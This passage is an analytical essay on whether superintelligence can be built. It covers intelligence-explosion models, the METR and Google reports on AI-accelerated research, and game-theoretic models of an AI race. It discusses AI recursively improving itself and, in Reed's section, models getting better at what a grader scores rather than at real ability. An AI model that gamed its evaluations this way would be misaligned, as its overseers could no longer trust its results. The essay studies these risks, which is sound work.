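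Progress toward superintelligence doesn't show that current methods can reach it, because they may hit a limit first. So far, AI's progress hasn't stopped in software or mathematics, where it is easiest to measure. In work that depends on judgement, nobody has measured progress for long enough to know how far it can go.

Sceptics can therefore accept Williams's claim about direction and still reject the race, since the race depends on speed. But they can no longer take a slow arrival for granted, because it is a forecast and several similar forecasts have failed in the past two years. Williams shares their doubt about speed, but says that they must allow that the believers might be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily on collective decisions.

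## Whether AI can improve itself past the human level

Many people who expect superintelligence soon expect AI to do most of the remaining research, including the last steps. If it can, the weaknesses of today's systems matter less, because later systems may find the missing ideas. Forecasts that extend past trends may then greatly underestimate how fast AI will improve.

### From Good's machine to automated research

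In 1965, I. J. Good argued in only a few lines that if a machine could design better machines than people can, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

Even if each machine can design a better one, progress could still level off. If the first improvement is 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%, however many machines follow. An intelligence explosion needs improvements that don't shrink like this and that arrive faster and faster.

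Good's argument started from a machine that was already better than us at everything. The modern argument starts earlier, with AI that can do AI research well. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which better AI acts as a larger and faster research staff, which then produces still better AI. Researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic co-wrote the paper with academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

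AI could do the work of far more researchers than the thousands that leading AI companies employ. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens, or fragments of text, per day. In one set of tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though they allow for a tenfold error in either direction. The calculation assumes that AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power to run than today's systems, which may be optimistic.

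Chan and colleagues focus on software because a company can use a better program almost immediately, while better chips require new factories. AI already does some of the work of improving AI. By Anthropic's figures, AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. But GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers could finish in hours or days.

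### A model of the feedback loop

Each improvement in AI adds research capacity, but it also uses up an easy discovery, which makes the next improvement harder. Whether self-improvement speeds up depends on which effect is stronger.

A simple model captures this with one number, r. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software efficiency is the amount of AI work that those chips can do, so doubling it doubles the research staff. Then r is the number of times efficiency doubles whenever the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency takes

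2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. The 2^(1/r) is how much more effort each doubling needs than the last, and the −1 in the exponent halves the time because twice as many researchers are working.

If r is 2, each doubling needs about 1.41 times as much effort as the one before but, with twice the staff, takes only about 0.71 times as long. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next four take about 8.5, 6, 4.2 and 3 months. Even an unlimited number of doublings would take no more than about 41 months in total, or 3.4 times as long as the first.

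If r is 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much effort as the one before, so it takes twice as long even with twice the staff. AI keeps improving itself, but the doublings take one year, then two, then four, and so on.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1,023 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 years |
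| 2 | 0.71 times | 3.3 years |

Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand, so the value of r makes the difference between a few years and a millennium.

The main published estimates come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), whom Chan and colleagues cite. They estimated central values between 1.2 and 1.9 from past data on three areas of AI research. The 90% intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), and two of the three include values at which progress would slow down.

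Chan and colleagues, who include Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, calculate that under the central estimates, starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

The calculation uses a more detailed model in which doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by about 2.6. Economists usually assume it less than doubles the rate, because researchers duplicate each other's work. If doubling the researchers exactly doubled the rate, with the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take nearly two years. That is still very fast, so the result depends much more on whether r is above 1 and stays there than on this assumption.

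The estimates of r may be too high. They come from years when companies were also adding computing power rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. They also use the number of people who published papers as a crude measure of research effort. However, most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after a model's main training, which could make them too low.

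### What the model leaves out

The most important omission is the computing power that experiments need. AI researchers test ideas by training models, and hiring more researchers doesn't supply more chips. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips for experiments. A thousand human researchers would get 100 chips each, while a million AI researchers would get a tenth of a chip each. The AI researchers might choose their experiments far better, but they couldn't run a thousand times as many.

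How much this matters depends on how large an experiment has to be. If an idea that works in a small model usually works in a large one, a tenth of a chip may be enough to learn something. But if researchers can judge an idea only at close to full size, the number of chips limits how fast research can go. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they do.

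Training also takes time. A leading model's main training run can last three months or more, which is as long as the fifth doubling takes in the example where r is 2. Companies can improve a model without repeating that run, but it is unclear how much they can improve it this way.

Data is another constraint, because the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. Models can improve without more text on tasks where a computer can check their attempts, but in biology, checking an attempt may require an experiment that takes weeks.

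### Thorstad's case against an explosion

Rendall and colleagues name two pieces as perhaps the strongest arguments against an intelligence explosion, one by the philosopher David Thorstad and the other by the writer Tom Reed. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but denies that it will then improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans. He gives five reasons to demand very strong evidence for such self-improvement, though he doesn't call it physically impossible.

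The claim is extraordinary. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad points out that rapid growth usually levels off. A famous 1960 model of the same kind predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

Thorstad is right to demand more evidence for a more extreme claim, but superintelligence doesn't require such extreme growth. A system only has to greatly exceed the best humans, which might take a few doublings from the human level. Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". His case is therefore much stronger against a godlike machine than against one that outperforms the best people in every profession.

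**Good ideas become harder to find.** A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first, and says this is a feature of the pond, so a cleverer fisherman can't change it.

The r model already includes this effect, and one of Thorstad's own examples shows why it needn't be decisive. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep chips improving at the same pace rose eighteenfold, or just over four doublings. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, or about 21 times. That is roughly five doublings of output for each doubling of effort, so r was about 5. This figure overstates the case for an explosion, because the effort included spending on equipment, which a software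 loop would have to do without. Still, the example shows that discoveries can become much harder to make while progress outpaces the growth in effort.

Thorstad's point is stronger if r falls over time. Chan and colleagues agree that r must eventually drop below 1, since software can't improve without limit, but they don't know how much progress is possible before it does.

If AI can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the remaining tenth, the whole process can never become more than ten times as fast. Thorstad thinks at least one part of AI research, such as building factories or generating power, will probably be hard to speed up.

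This is a good argument against unlimited acceleration, but progress at ten times the present rate would still fit a decade of progress into each year, which might well be enough to produce superintelligence. The remaining tenth of the work may also shrink as AI learns to do more of it. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could overcome such bottlenecks, though they say nobody has good data on which tasks will stay difficult.

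**Physics limits how far hardware can improve.** The transistors in the best chips are only about ten atoms across, so they can't keep shrinking for long. Packing in more of them also requires more energy and costlier factories. Software can improve without smaller transistors, though it will have limits of its own. A limit on AI need not be near the human level, and the physics of brains and chips gives little reason to expect it there.

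**Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power.** The number of transistors on a leading chip rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Thorstad cites research that found exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and other tasks.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that this last result depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithms of a player's strength, which determines the odds of winning. If a player's rating rises steadily by 400 points a decade, the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow tenfold each decade. The same progress is linear in ratings and exponential in odds, and neither scale is obviously the right one.

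This also counts against anyone who predicts that intelligence will grow exponentially without saying how to measure it. Thorstad can fairly ask for a measure, and ask why a high score on it would bring the powers people expect.

Thorstad also criticises Chalmers for relying on a single comparison, between Alan Turing and an average person, to argue that more intelligent designers produce proportionately better designs. Turing worked when computing was new and easy discoveries were plentiful, so his success is weak evidence about later stages. The estimates of r rest on far more data but have a similar weakness, because they describe past research by people, and an explosion would require them to hold for a vastly larger workforce of machines.

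### Why the length of each round matters

In the simple model, growth becomes infinite in a finite time whenever r is above 1. Ord argues that this would require the rounds of improvement to become almost instantaneous.

He calls the length of a round the generation time. It runs from when one system starts work on an improvement to when the improved system can start work on the next. If every round takes at least three months, at most 40 fit into ten years. Each adds a finite improvement, however large, so the total is also finite.

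Ord proves that growth through rounds of self-improvement reaches infinity in a finite time only if the lengths of the rounds have a finite sum and the improvements add up without limit. Rounds lasting a year, half a year, a third, a quarter and so on would take forever in total, even though each is shorter than the last. If the first round took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, they would all fit within two years.

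A system that takes three months to build a successor eight times as good has a generation time of three months but an average doubling time of one month. The doubling time can therefore keep shrinking even when the generation time can't.

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. An AI can rewrite the tools around it in seconds, but that alone probably wouldn't take it far. Designing a better training process takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. He thinks a plausible explosion would begin at the pace of human research, speed up as AI took over more of the work, settle into much faster but steady exponential growth, and then level off. It could level off well short of perfect intelligence, for example because the AI that started the process was limited in some way.

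None of this makes rapid progress unlikely. Growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite, and Ord warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up would be dangerous. His paper therefore rejects infinite growth, the least believable part of the explosion story, but leaves open the rapid progress that matters for reaching superintelligence.

### Getting better at the wrong thing

In the 2026 essay *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed accepts that AI may soon automate AI research. He denies that AI which is superhuman in every field would quickly follow, because he thinks progress will slow for lack of information about whether an attempt really worked. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

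A company that wants an AI to give excellent advice on running a hospital can train it inside a data centre against another program that grades the advice. After a million rounds of training, the AI will be superb at producing advice that scores well. If the grader is wrong about hospitals, the advice will be wrong in the same ways, and more computing power won't reveal the mistakes. Only trying the advice in real hospitals can reveal them, and that may take years. In Reed's view, a data centre full of brilliant researchers, cut off from the world, would produce explosive growth in test scores and much less growth in general ability.

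Ord also argues that because much recent progress has come from training on problems with checkable answers, even unlimited computing power might not produce skill where answers can't be checked. In November, METR found that models did well at checkable work but poorly at designing useful tests, which is consistent with this argument.

One reply is that a company can partly check the ability to learn itself, by inventing thousands of unfamiliar games and measuring how quickly a model masters them. An AI that became far better at learning from a little experience would need less feedback from hospitals. But Reed's worry applies here too, because a model might become very good at invented games without becoming good at learning a real job.

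His argument is also less reassuring about the race than it first appears, because programming, hacking and much of AI engineering give quick feedback. A company could therefore gain a dangerous lead in those fields even if its AI remained mediocre at managing a hospital.

### What the companies' records show

This debate had almost no direct evidence until METR published an assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

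METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). On a combined index of test scores, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought that other causes had probably played a part in late 2025.

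Earlier in 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that a one-off jump in model size was a more plausible cause of Anthropic's recent gains than a feedback loop. But METR, which had much better access, was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

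Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking this properly, and METR says much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways. The company's public statements were also more cautious than its private ones. In August it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same document. In a separate review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

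If the rate of progress stays at twice its old level, AI will advance faster but steadily. An explosion would require the rate to keep rising. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. But Ord shows that measurements over a short period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because an explosion depends on how the returns change later.

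The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in Google DeepMind's own work. It also found that AI was automating some components of the research while humans remained involved.

The company's leaders have sounded more excited. In the same month, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was starting on the loop of recursive self-improvement, with researchers and models building the next version together, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *布林谈Gemini 4* (2026). In an interview the *Financial Times* published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called self-improvement a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. Faisal notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the loop ran on its own.

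### How both reports can be true

Anthropic and Google may differ in how well they have used AI in their research. METR and Google also measured different things. METR's estimate rests mainly on test scores for well-specified tasks, while Google's finding concerns the whole research process. AI can greatly speed up one part of that process without speeding up the whole very much. If writing code takes up a fifth of a project and AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the whole project becomes only about 1.2 times as fast.

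Kavukcuoglu's remarks needn't contradict Google's own report either. AI could contribute a great deal to progress without accelerating it if the research is becoming harder. Chip designers needed eighteen times as much research effort just to keep up their old pace, and AI labour may likewise be only maintaining the pace of progress at Google. "Recursive self-improvement" is also a broad term. Ord uses it for everything from AI that gives human researchers a little help to AI that does all the work, and only the latter resembles what Good had in mind.

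The dates also differ. Google released three more Gemini 4 models in the weeks after its report, and the help from AI may have grown in that time. A chief executive promoting new products has a motive to make the technology sound impressive, and a company can benefit from a safety report that finds nothing alarming. METR's outside assessment therefore deserves more weight than either account, although the redactions limit how much.

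For premise 3, that nobody has shown superintelligence to be buildable, METR's assessment is the more important of the two. El Louadi wrote in 2025 that there was no recorded instance of the intelligence explosion Good described. That is still true, but there is now fairly good evidence of its first step, AI that noticeably speeds up the creation of better AI. This makes it more likely that known methods lead to superintelligence, because the methods now include the AI's own research, but it doesn't show that they do. The speed-up concerns tasks with clear answers, where Reed would expect to see one.

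Google's finding supports sceptics who doubt that superintelligence will come *soon*. Google's AI wrote most of its production code, but research as a whole didn't get significantly faster. A company can still reach superintelligence without an intelligence explosion, by making steady progress for long enough, so neither Google's finding nor Thorstad's arguments show that superintelligence is unattainable.

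The effect on timing could be large even if the loop never runs away. If superintelligence were 20 years off at the old rate of progress, a lasting doubling of that rate would cut the wait to 10 years, and a tenfold speed-up would cut it to two. Forecasts therefore depend heavily on the size of the speed-up, which only the companies can measure well. Chan and colleagues want governments to require standard reports on it, including how companies divide their spending between human researchers, experiments and running AI researchers. Ord would add generation times to these reports. Without such figures from several companies over several years, nobody can show whether r is above or below 1.

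## Whether to race for something that may not exist

Nobody has shown that superintelligence can be built, let alone within the years that matter to the race, so premise 3 is true as it stands. But it counts against racing only when combined with premise 4, that nobody should make large sacrifices for a goal that nobody has shown to be attainable. That rule about decisions can be tested on cases unrelated to AI.

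### Unproven, unlikely and impossible

In the spring of 1940, American physicists were trying to find out whether uranium could sustain a chain reaction. According to Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, their experiments hadn't settled the matter but had come closer to proving that it could than that it couldn't.

Calling a goal unproven describes the evidence, and the goal's chance of success could still be 1% or 99%. Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis until November 2026, but most mathematicians were confident that it was true. Calling a goal unlikely is a claim about its probability and needs support, such as Dettmers's argument that progress is becoming too expensive. Calling it impossible needs even stronger support, such as a law of nature.

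Premise 4 sounds right for a perpetual-motion machine, which physics rules out, and for a one-in-a-million chance of a modest reward. In both cases we know much more than that the goal is unproven, so neither shows that the premise holds for a goal that might have a 10% or a 50% chance of success.

### Expected value

The standard way to compare uncertain options is to calculate the expected value of each one, by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results.

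Suppose an oil company can drill a well for $10 million and has a 20% chance of finding oil worth $80 million. The expected return is $16 million, $6 million more than the cost, so drilling is a good bet even though it will probably fail. If the chance is only 5%, the expected return is $4 million and the well is a bad bet. Nobody has shown that there is oil in either case, so premise 4 would rule out both wells.

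The company may also have a cheaper option. If a $500,000 survey could reveal for certain whether there was oil, the company could drill only if there was. Even with a 5% chance of oil, the expected profit would be $3 million (5% of $70 million, minus the survey). A lack of proof is often a reason to look for evidence before spending heavily, rather than to give up. In a race, however, a rival may drill during the survey.

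Mark Zuckerberg defended Meta's spending with an informal version of this reasoning in September 2025. Fortune (2025) reported him saying that misspending "a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that he saw more risk in building too slowly. If superintelligence was possible in three years and Meta had planned for five, he argued, the company would be badly placed for what he expected to be the most important technology in history.

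The reasoning is sound in form, but Zuckerberg gave no probabilities. If the extra spending is $200 billion and being late would cost Meta $1 trillion, the spending is worthwhile only if it has at least a 20% chance of preventing that loss. For that to happen, superintelligence has to arrive early, Meta has to be late without the money, and the money has to prevent the delay. If each has a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the overall chance is only 12.5%. Zuckerberg was also counting only Meta's losses, not anyone else's.

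### Who has to prove what

A defender of premise 4 could reply that the burden of proof lies with the people who want to race. In a debate, whoever makes a claim should support it. Executives who say that superintelligence is a few years away should give the public some evidence, and so should anyone who calls it a fairy tale.

Decisions are different, because nobody can avoid them by suspending judgement. A government that waits for proof has decided not to race for now, which also has consequences. Courts, which must also decide without certainty, set the standard of proof according to which mistake would be worse. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt because most people think it worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one, while civil courts usually require only that a claim be more likely true than not. Supporters and opponents of the race disagree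 about whether it would be worse to race for nothing or to hold back while a rival succeeds, and they can't settle who bears the burden of proof until they resolve much of that disagreement.

There is good reason to put some burden on the racers, because many of the risks fall on people who never agreed to them. Investors' consent is enough when a company risks only their money, but a company that makes a catastrophe more likely owes a justification to everyone it endangers.

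But it would be strange for those people to demand proof of feasibility, because anyone who fears losing control of a superintelligence would have more reason to worry if a company proved it could build one. The company owes them a good case that the benefits of racing outweigh the harms, and the chance of success is only one part of that case. Sceptics who treat the danger as imaginary also have to allow for the possibility that they are wrong, as Williams argues.

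### A race between two sides

Holding back is no longer safe once there is a rival, as the simple game below shows. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

Two sides each decide whether to race. Let p be the chance that superintelligence is attainable in the relevant years. If it is, a side that races alone is sure to build it, and if both race, each has a 50% chance of building it first. The winner gains 100 and the loser loses 100. A side that races loses 5 whether or not it succeeds. A superintelligence built in a race is dangerous, so each side loses a further 60 in expectation if anyone builds one.

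If both race, each is as likely to gain 100 as to lose 100, which leaves only the danger and the cost, or −60p − 5. A side that races alone expects 40p − 5, because it gains 100 and loses 60 if superintelligence is attainable. A side that holds back while its rival races expects −160p.

| A side's expected result | Formula | p = 0.02 | p = 0.08 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides race | −60p − 5 | −6.2 | −9.8 | −35 |
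| It races alone | 40p − 5 | −4.2 | −1.8 | 15 |
| Only its rival races | −160p | −3.2 | −12.8 | −80 |
| Neither side races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the rival races, racing is the better choice when −60p − 5 > −160p, which means p > 0.05. If the rival holds back, racing is the better choice when 40p − 5 > 0, which means p > 0.125.

At p = 0.02, holding back is best whatever the rival does. A side this doubtful should let its rival waste the money and accept the small risk that the rival succeeds.

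At p = 0.5, racing is each side's best choice whatever the rival does, so both race and get −35, although both would have got 0 if neither had raced. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe. The two sides can face this dilemma without having proof, or even thinking success more likely than not.

At p = 0.08, each side should do what the other does. If the rival holds back, racing leaves a side with −1.8 instead of 0, but if the rival races, holding back leaves it with −12.8 instead of −9.8. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. A side should race if it thinks its rival is more than 37.5% likely to race, so suspicion alone can start a race that neither side wants.

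*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the real competition between the United States and China is a trust dilemma, but for a different reason. It assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and argues that racing for it is so dangerous that both countries would prefer mutual restraint. In the game above, doubt about feasibility discourages a country from racing alone, as danger does in the paper's argument.

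The thresholds depend heavily on the invented numbers. If racing cost 50 instead of 5, it would be worthwhile against a racing rival only if p were above 0.5, and never against one who held back. A shared danger above 100 would also make racing alone pointless, even if success were certain. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms in a similar position, which would rather stop if and only if their rivals stop. The game also ignores half-measures and assumes that a second racer makes superintelligence neither more likely nor more dangerous.

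"Not shown" is true in all three columns of the table, so premise 4 leads to the same recommendation in each. That recommendation is good at 0.02. At 0.08, it is good only for a side that expects its rival to follow it too. At 0.5, a side that follows it alone gets the worst result in the table.

The two sides may also disagree about p. Suppose one side thinks it is 0.08 and the other thinks it is 0.5. The optimist will race whatever the doubter does, and the doubter, knowing this, will race too. A sceptic who wants to stop a race therefore has to persuade both sides. Each side might want the sceptic to persuade the other, because at p = 0.5 a side that races alone gets 15 instead of −35. So a government that hears its rival dismiss superintelligence has some reason to wonder whether the rival means it.

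### Enormous stakes and tiny probabilities

If every number in the game except the cost of racing were 1,000 times as large, the thresholds would fall to 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 8,000. A supporter of racing could justify it at any probability above zero by assuming large enough stakes, which looks like a fault in the method.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) gives the standard illustration. An unarmed mugger offers to use magic to give Blaise Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in exchange for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion, so the offer has an expected value of 100 happy days, compared with the one he would give up. Because he is committed to maximising expected value, he hands over the wallet.

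Finding a rule that protects Pascal is harder than it looks. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives a 99.9% chance of ten years. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each swap seems well worth making, but after 50,000 of them the person has traded a guaranteed year for less than one chance in 10^21 of an unimaginably long life.

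Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory has to accept something unpleasant. A reckless theory approves of the whole series of swaps, while a timid one lets people refuse some swap even though it offers an arbitrarily large gain for a tiny extra risk. The only alternative is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) takes a more relaxed view of the same story, arguing that people managed without formal decision theory for most of history and can set it aside when it gives absurd results.

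So a sceptic can reasonably refuse to act on tiny chances of astronomical rewards. But this objection applies only if the chance of superintelligence is tiny. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* notes that people sometimes wrongly apply the label to any high-stakes decision, however likely the outcome. The 2023 survey that gave even odds by 2047 may be far too optimistic, but nothing in the evidence supports a figure like one in 10 quadrillion. The objection is stronger against claims about a single decision, because the chance that one more data centre determines who controls the world is much smaller than the chance that superintelligence is feasible.

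Enormous stakes are also a problem for supporters of the race, because the dangers grow along with the prize. When the stakes are 1,000 times as large, the cost of racing hardly matters, and neither does p unless it is minute. If one side's rival is holding back, that side's decision then depends on whether the prize of 100,000 is larger than the danger of 60,000. Supporters who point to the size of the prize therefore make the argument from unproven feasibility nearly irrelevant, but they also make the decision depend on how dangerous superintelligence would be.

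### Learning from failure

The probability p should change as the race goes on. If superintelligence is attainable, somebody should eventually build it, so each year without success is some evidence that it isn't.

Suppose that success is the only news anyone ever gets. If superintelligence is attainable, let it arrive at a constant rate λ per year. A side that began with belief p should, after t years without success, have the belief

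p·exp(−λt) / (p·exp(−λt) + 1 − p)

The term exp(−λt) is the chance of having had no success after t years even though success is possible. With λ = 0.2, an attainable superintelligence would take five years on average. A side that starts with a probability of 0.5 that superintelligence is attainable should lower it to 0.27 after five years of failure, 0.12 after ten and 0.05 after fifteen. If nothing else in the game changed, racing would stop being the best response to a rival that holds back just before the ten-year mark. Shortly before the fifteenth year, each side would do better to hold back whatever the other did.

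Failure is weaker evidence when success was expected to take longer. If λ is 0.02, so that success would take 50 years on average, five years of failure reduce the belief only from 0.5 to about 0.48. The sixty years without an intelligence explosion that El Louadi cites are weak evidence for the same reason, since λ was close to zero for most of that time.

Economists have studied races of this kind since the early 1990s. In earlier models, firms didn't know when an invention would come but assumed it would. *Dynamic Research-and-Development Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997) models firms that are unsure how easy the invention is. As time passes without success, they grow more pessimistic, cut their research and may leave the race.

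Hussain's *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties* solves a similar model exactly. A firm's research effort equals the effort it would make if it were sure the invention was possible, multiplied by the probability it currently assigns to that. More rivals raise effort at first, because each firm wants to win, but lower it later, because the failures of many firms lower everyone's belief sooner. In the formula above, two independent racers with λ = 0.2 each would bring the belief down to 0.12 in five years instead of ten.

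Hussain's example is cold fusion, which is nuclear fusion at room temperature. In 1989, two scientists at the University of Utah announced that they had apparently achieved it in a single experiment. They announced the result before verifying it because they were afraid a rival team would announce first. Laboratories rushed to repeat the experiment, but most failed, and research shrank to a small, steady effort by people who still believed in cold fusion.

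The race for cold fusion largely corrected itself, but the race for superintelligence may do so more slowly. Most leading companies use similar methods, so ten failures would provide much less than ten times the evidence of one, and would count mainly against the shared method. Private firms also don't always respond to doubt as society would want. *Experimentation in Dynamic R&D Competition* (Dosis and Muthoo, 2019) found that firms racing for a project that may not be viable can experiment too much in some cases and stop too early in others.

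The biggest difference is that companies also learn from intermediate results. Long before anyone builds superintelligence, they produce systems that do part of what it would do. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, pointed out that a rival's success at an intermediate stage discourages a firm by putting the rival ahead, but also encourages it by suggesting that the project is easier than people feared. Choi sums up the second reaction as "If you can do that, why not me?" If the encouragement is stronger, a firm that has fallen behind will speed up.

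The size of this effect depends on how surprising the partial success would be if the final goal were out of reach. Suppose that after five years of failure the belief that superintelligence is attainable is 0.27, and a laboratory then gets a result that is three times as likely if the belief is true as if it is false. The odds triple and the belief rises to about 0.52, so one result offsets the five years of failure. If the result were equally likely either way, the belief shouldn't change.

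People who see the same AI results can therefore reasonably draw different conclusions from them. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis should have shaken anyone who thought that language models could only recombine what people had already written. But someone who agrees with Reed that training on checkable problems makes models brilliant at those problems and at little else would have expected such proofs even if superintelligence is unattainable. For that person, steady progress in work that depends on judgement would be much stronger evidence that superintelligence is possible.

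Outsiders also see an incomplete record, because companies choose what to announce. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) studies firms that can reveal or hide an intermediate success. A laboratory has a reason to publicise its progress if it wants investors, and a reason to hide it if it fears Choi's effect on its rivals.

### Whether doubt makes racers careful

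A race towards an uncertain goal would be less worrying if the uncertainty made the racers more cautious. The best-known model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), does not address whether uncertainty has this effect. It assumes that somebody will build a powerful AI and examines how safely they will do it.

In the model, each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The teams also have some degree of enmity. At maximum enmity, each team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

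Suppose two such bitter enemies are racing, and capability can vary by as much as safety can. If neither knows how capable either team is, the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. For two teams, the chance rises to 67% if each knows its own capability, and is the same if each knows both. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that information increased the danger. A team that knows it is weak, or that its rival is close behind, has more reason to cut corners.

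They add that the state of ignorance was close to the real situation in 2013. Research groups knew what resources they had, but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. If they were right, the race should become more dangerous as doubts about feasibility disappear.

Simple doubt about whether the AI can be built has no such calming effect in their model. Safety and winning both matter only if someone builds it. Adding a chance p that the AI is possible multiplies both the benefit and the harm of cutting corners by p, so each team chooses the same level of safety as before. This kind of doubt can keep a team out of an expensive race, but it doesn't make teams already in the race more careful.

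Doubt about whether extra effort brings a team closer to winning is different. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extend the model to include luck. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance nearly guarantees victory. In their formula, a state with performance k₁ beats one with k₂ with probability

exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂))

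where m measures decisiveness. With a lead of 0.1, a state has a 52% chance of winning if m is 1 and a 99% chance if m is 50. Cutting corners to gain that lead is hardly worth the danger in the first case, but very tempting in the second. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that risk generally rises with decisiveness. Information about rivals can reduce it, because a state that learns it is far behind may stop trying, but in a highly decisive race this benefit is outweighed by the fierce competition between states that learn they are close.

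Few of these models directly include doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) has a variable for this uncertainty and also assumes a 15% risk of catastrophe for a country that races.

### The atomic bomb

The atomic bomb is the most famous case of a race that began before anyone knew whether the goal was attainable. Emery-Xu and colleagues, drawing on Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), report that in 1939 and 1940 estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. A bomb that needed 44 tons would have been useless as a weapon. At the time, American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission in open journals.

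Early in 1940 two physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, argued in a memorandum that a small amount of sufficiently pure uranium-235 would explode. The British government set up the MAUD Committee to investigate. In the United States, a committee under the physicist Arthur Compton considered in May 1941 whether the research deserved more money. *Report of the Uranium Committee* recommended six months of intensified effort, the equivalent of the oil company's survey, after which the results should give a better idea of what to do next.

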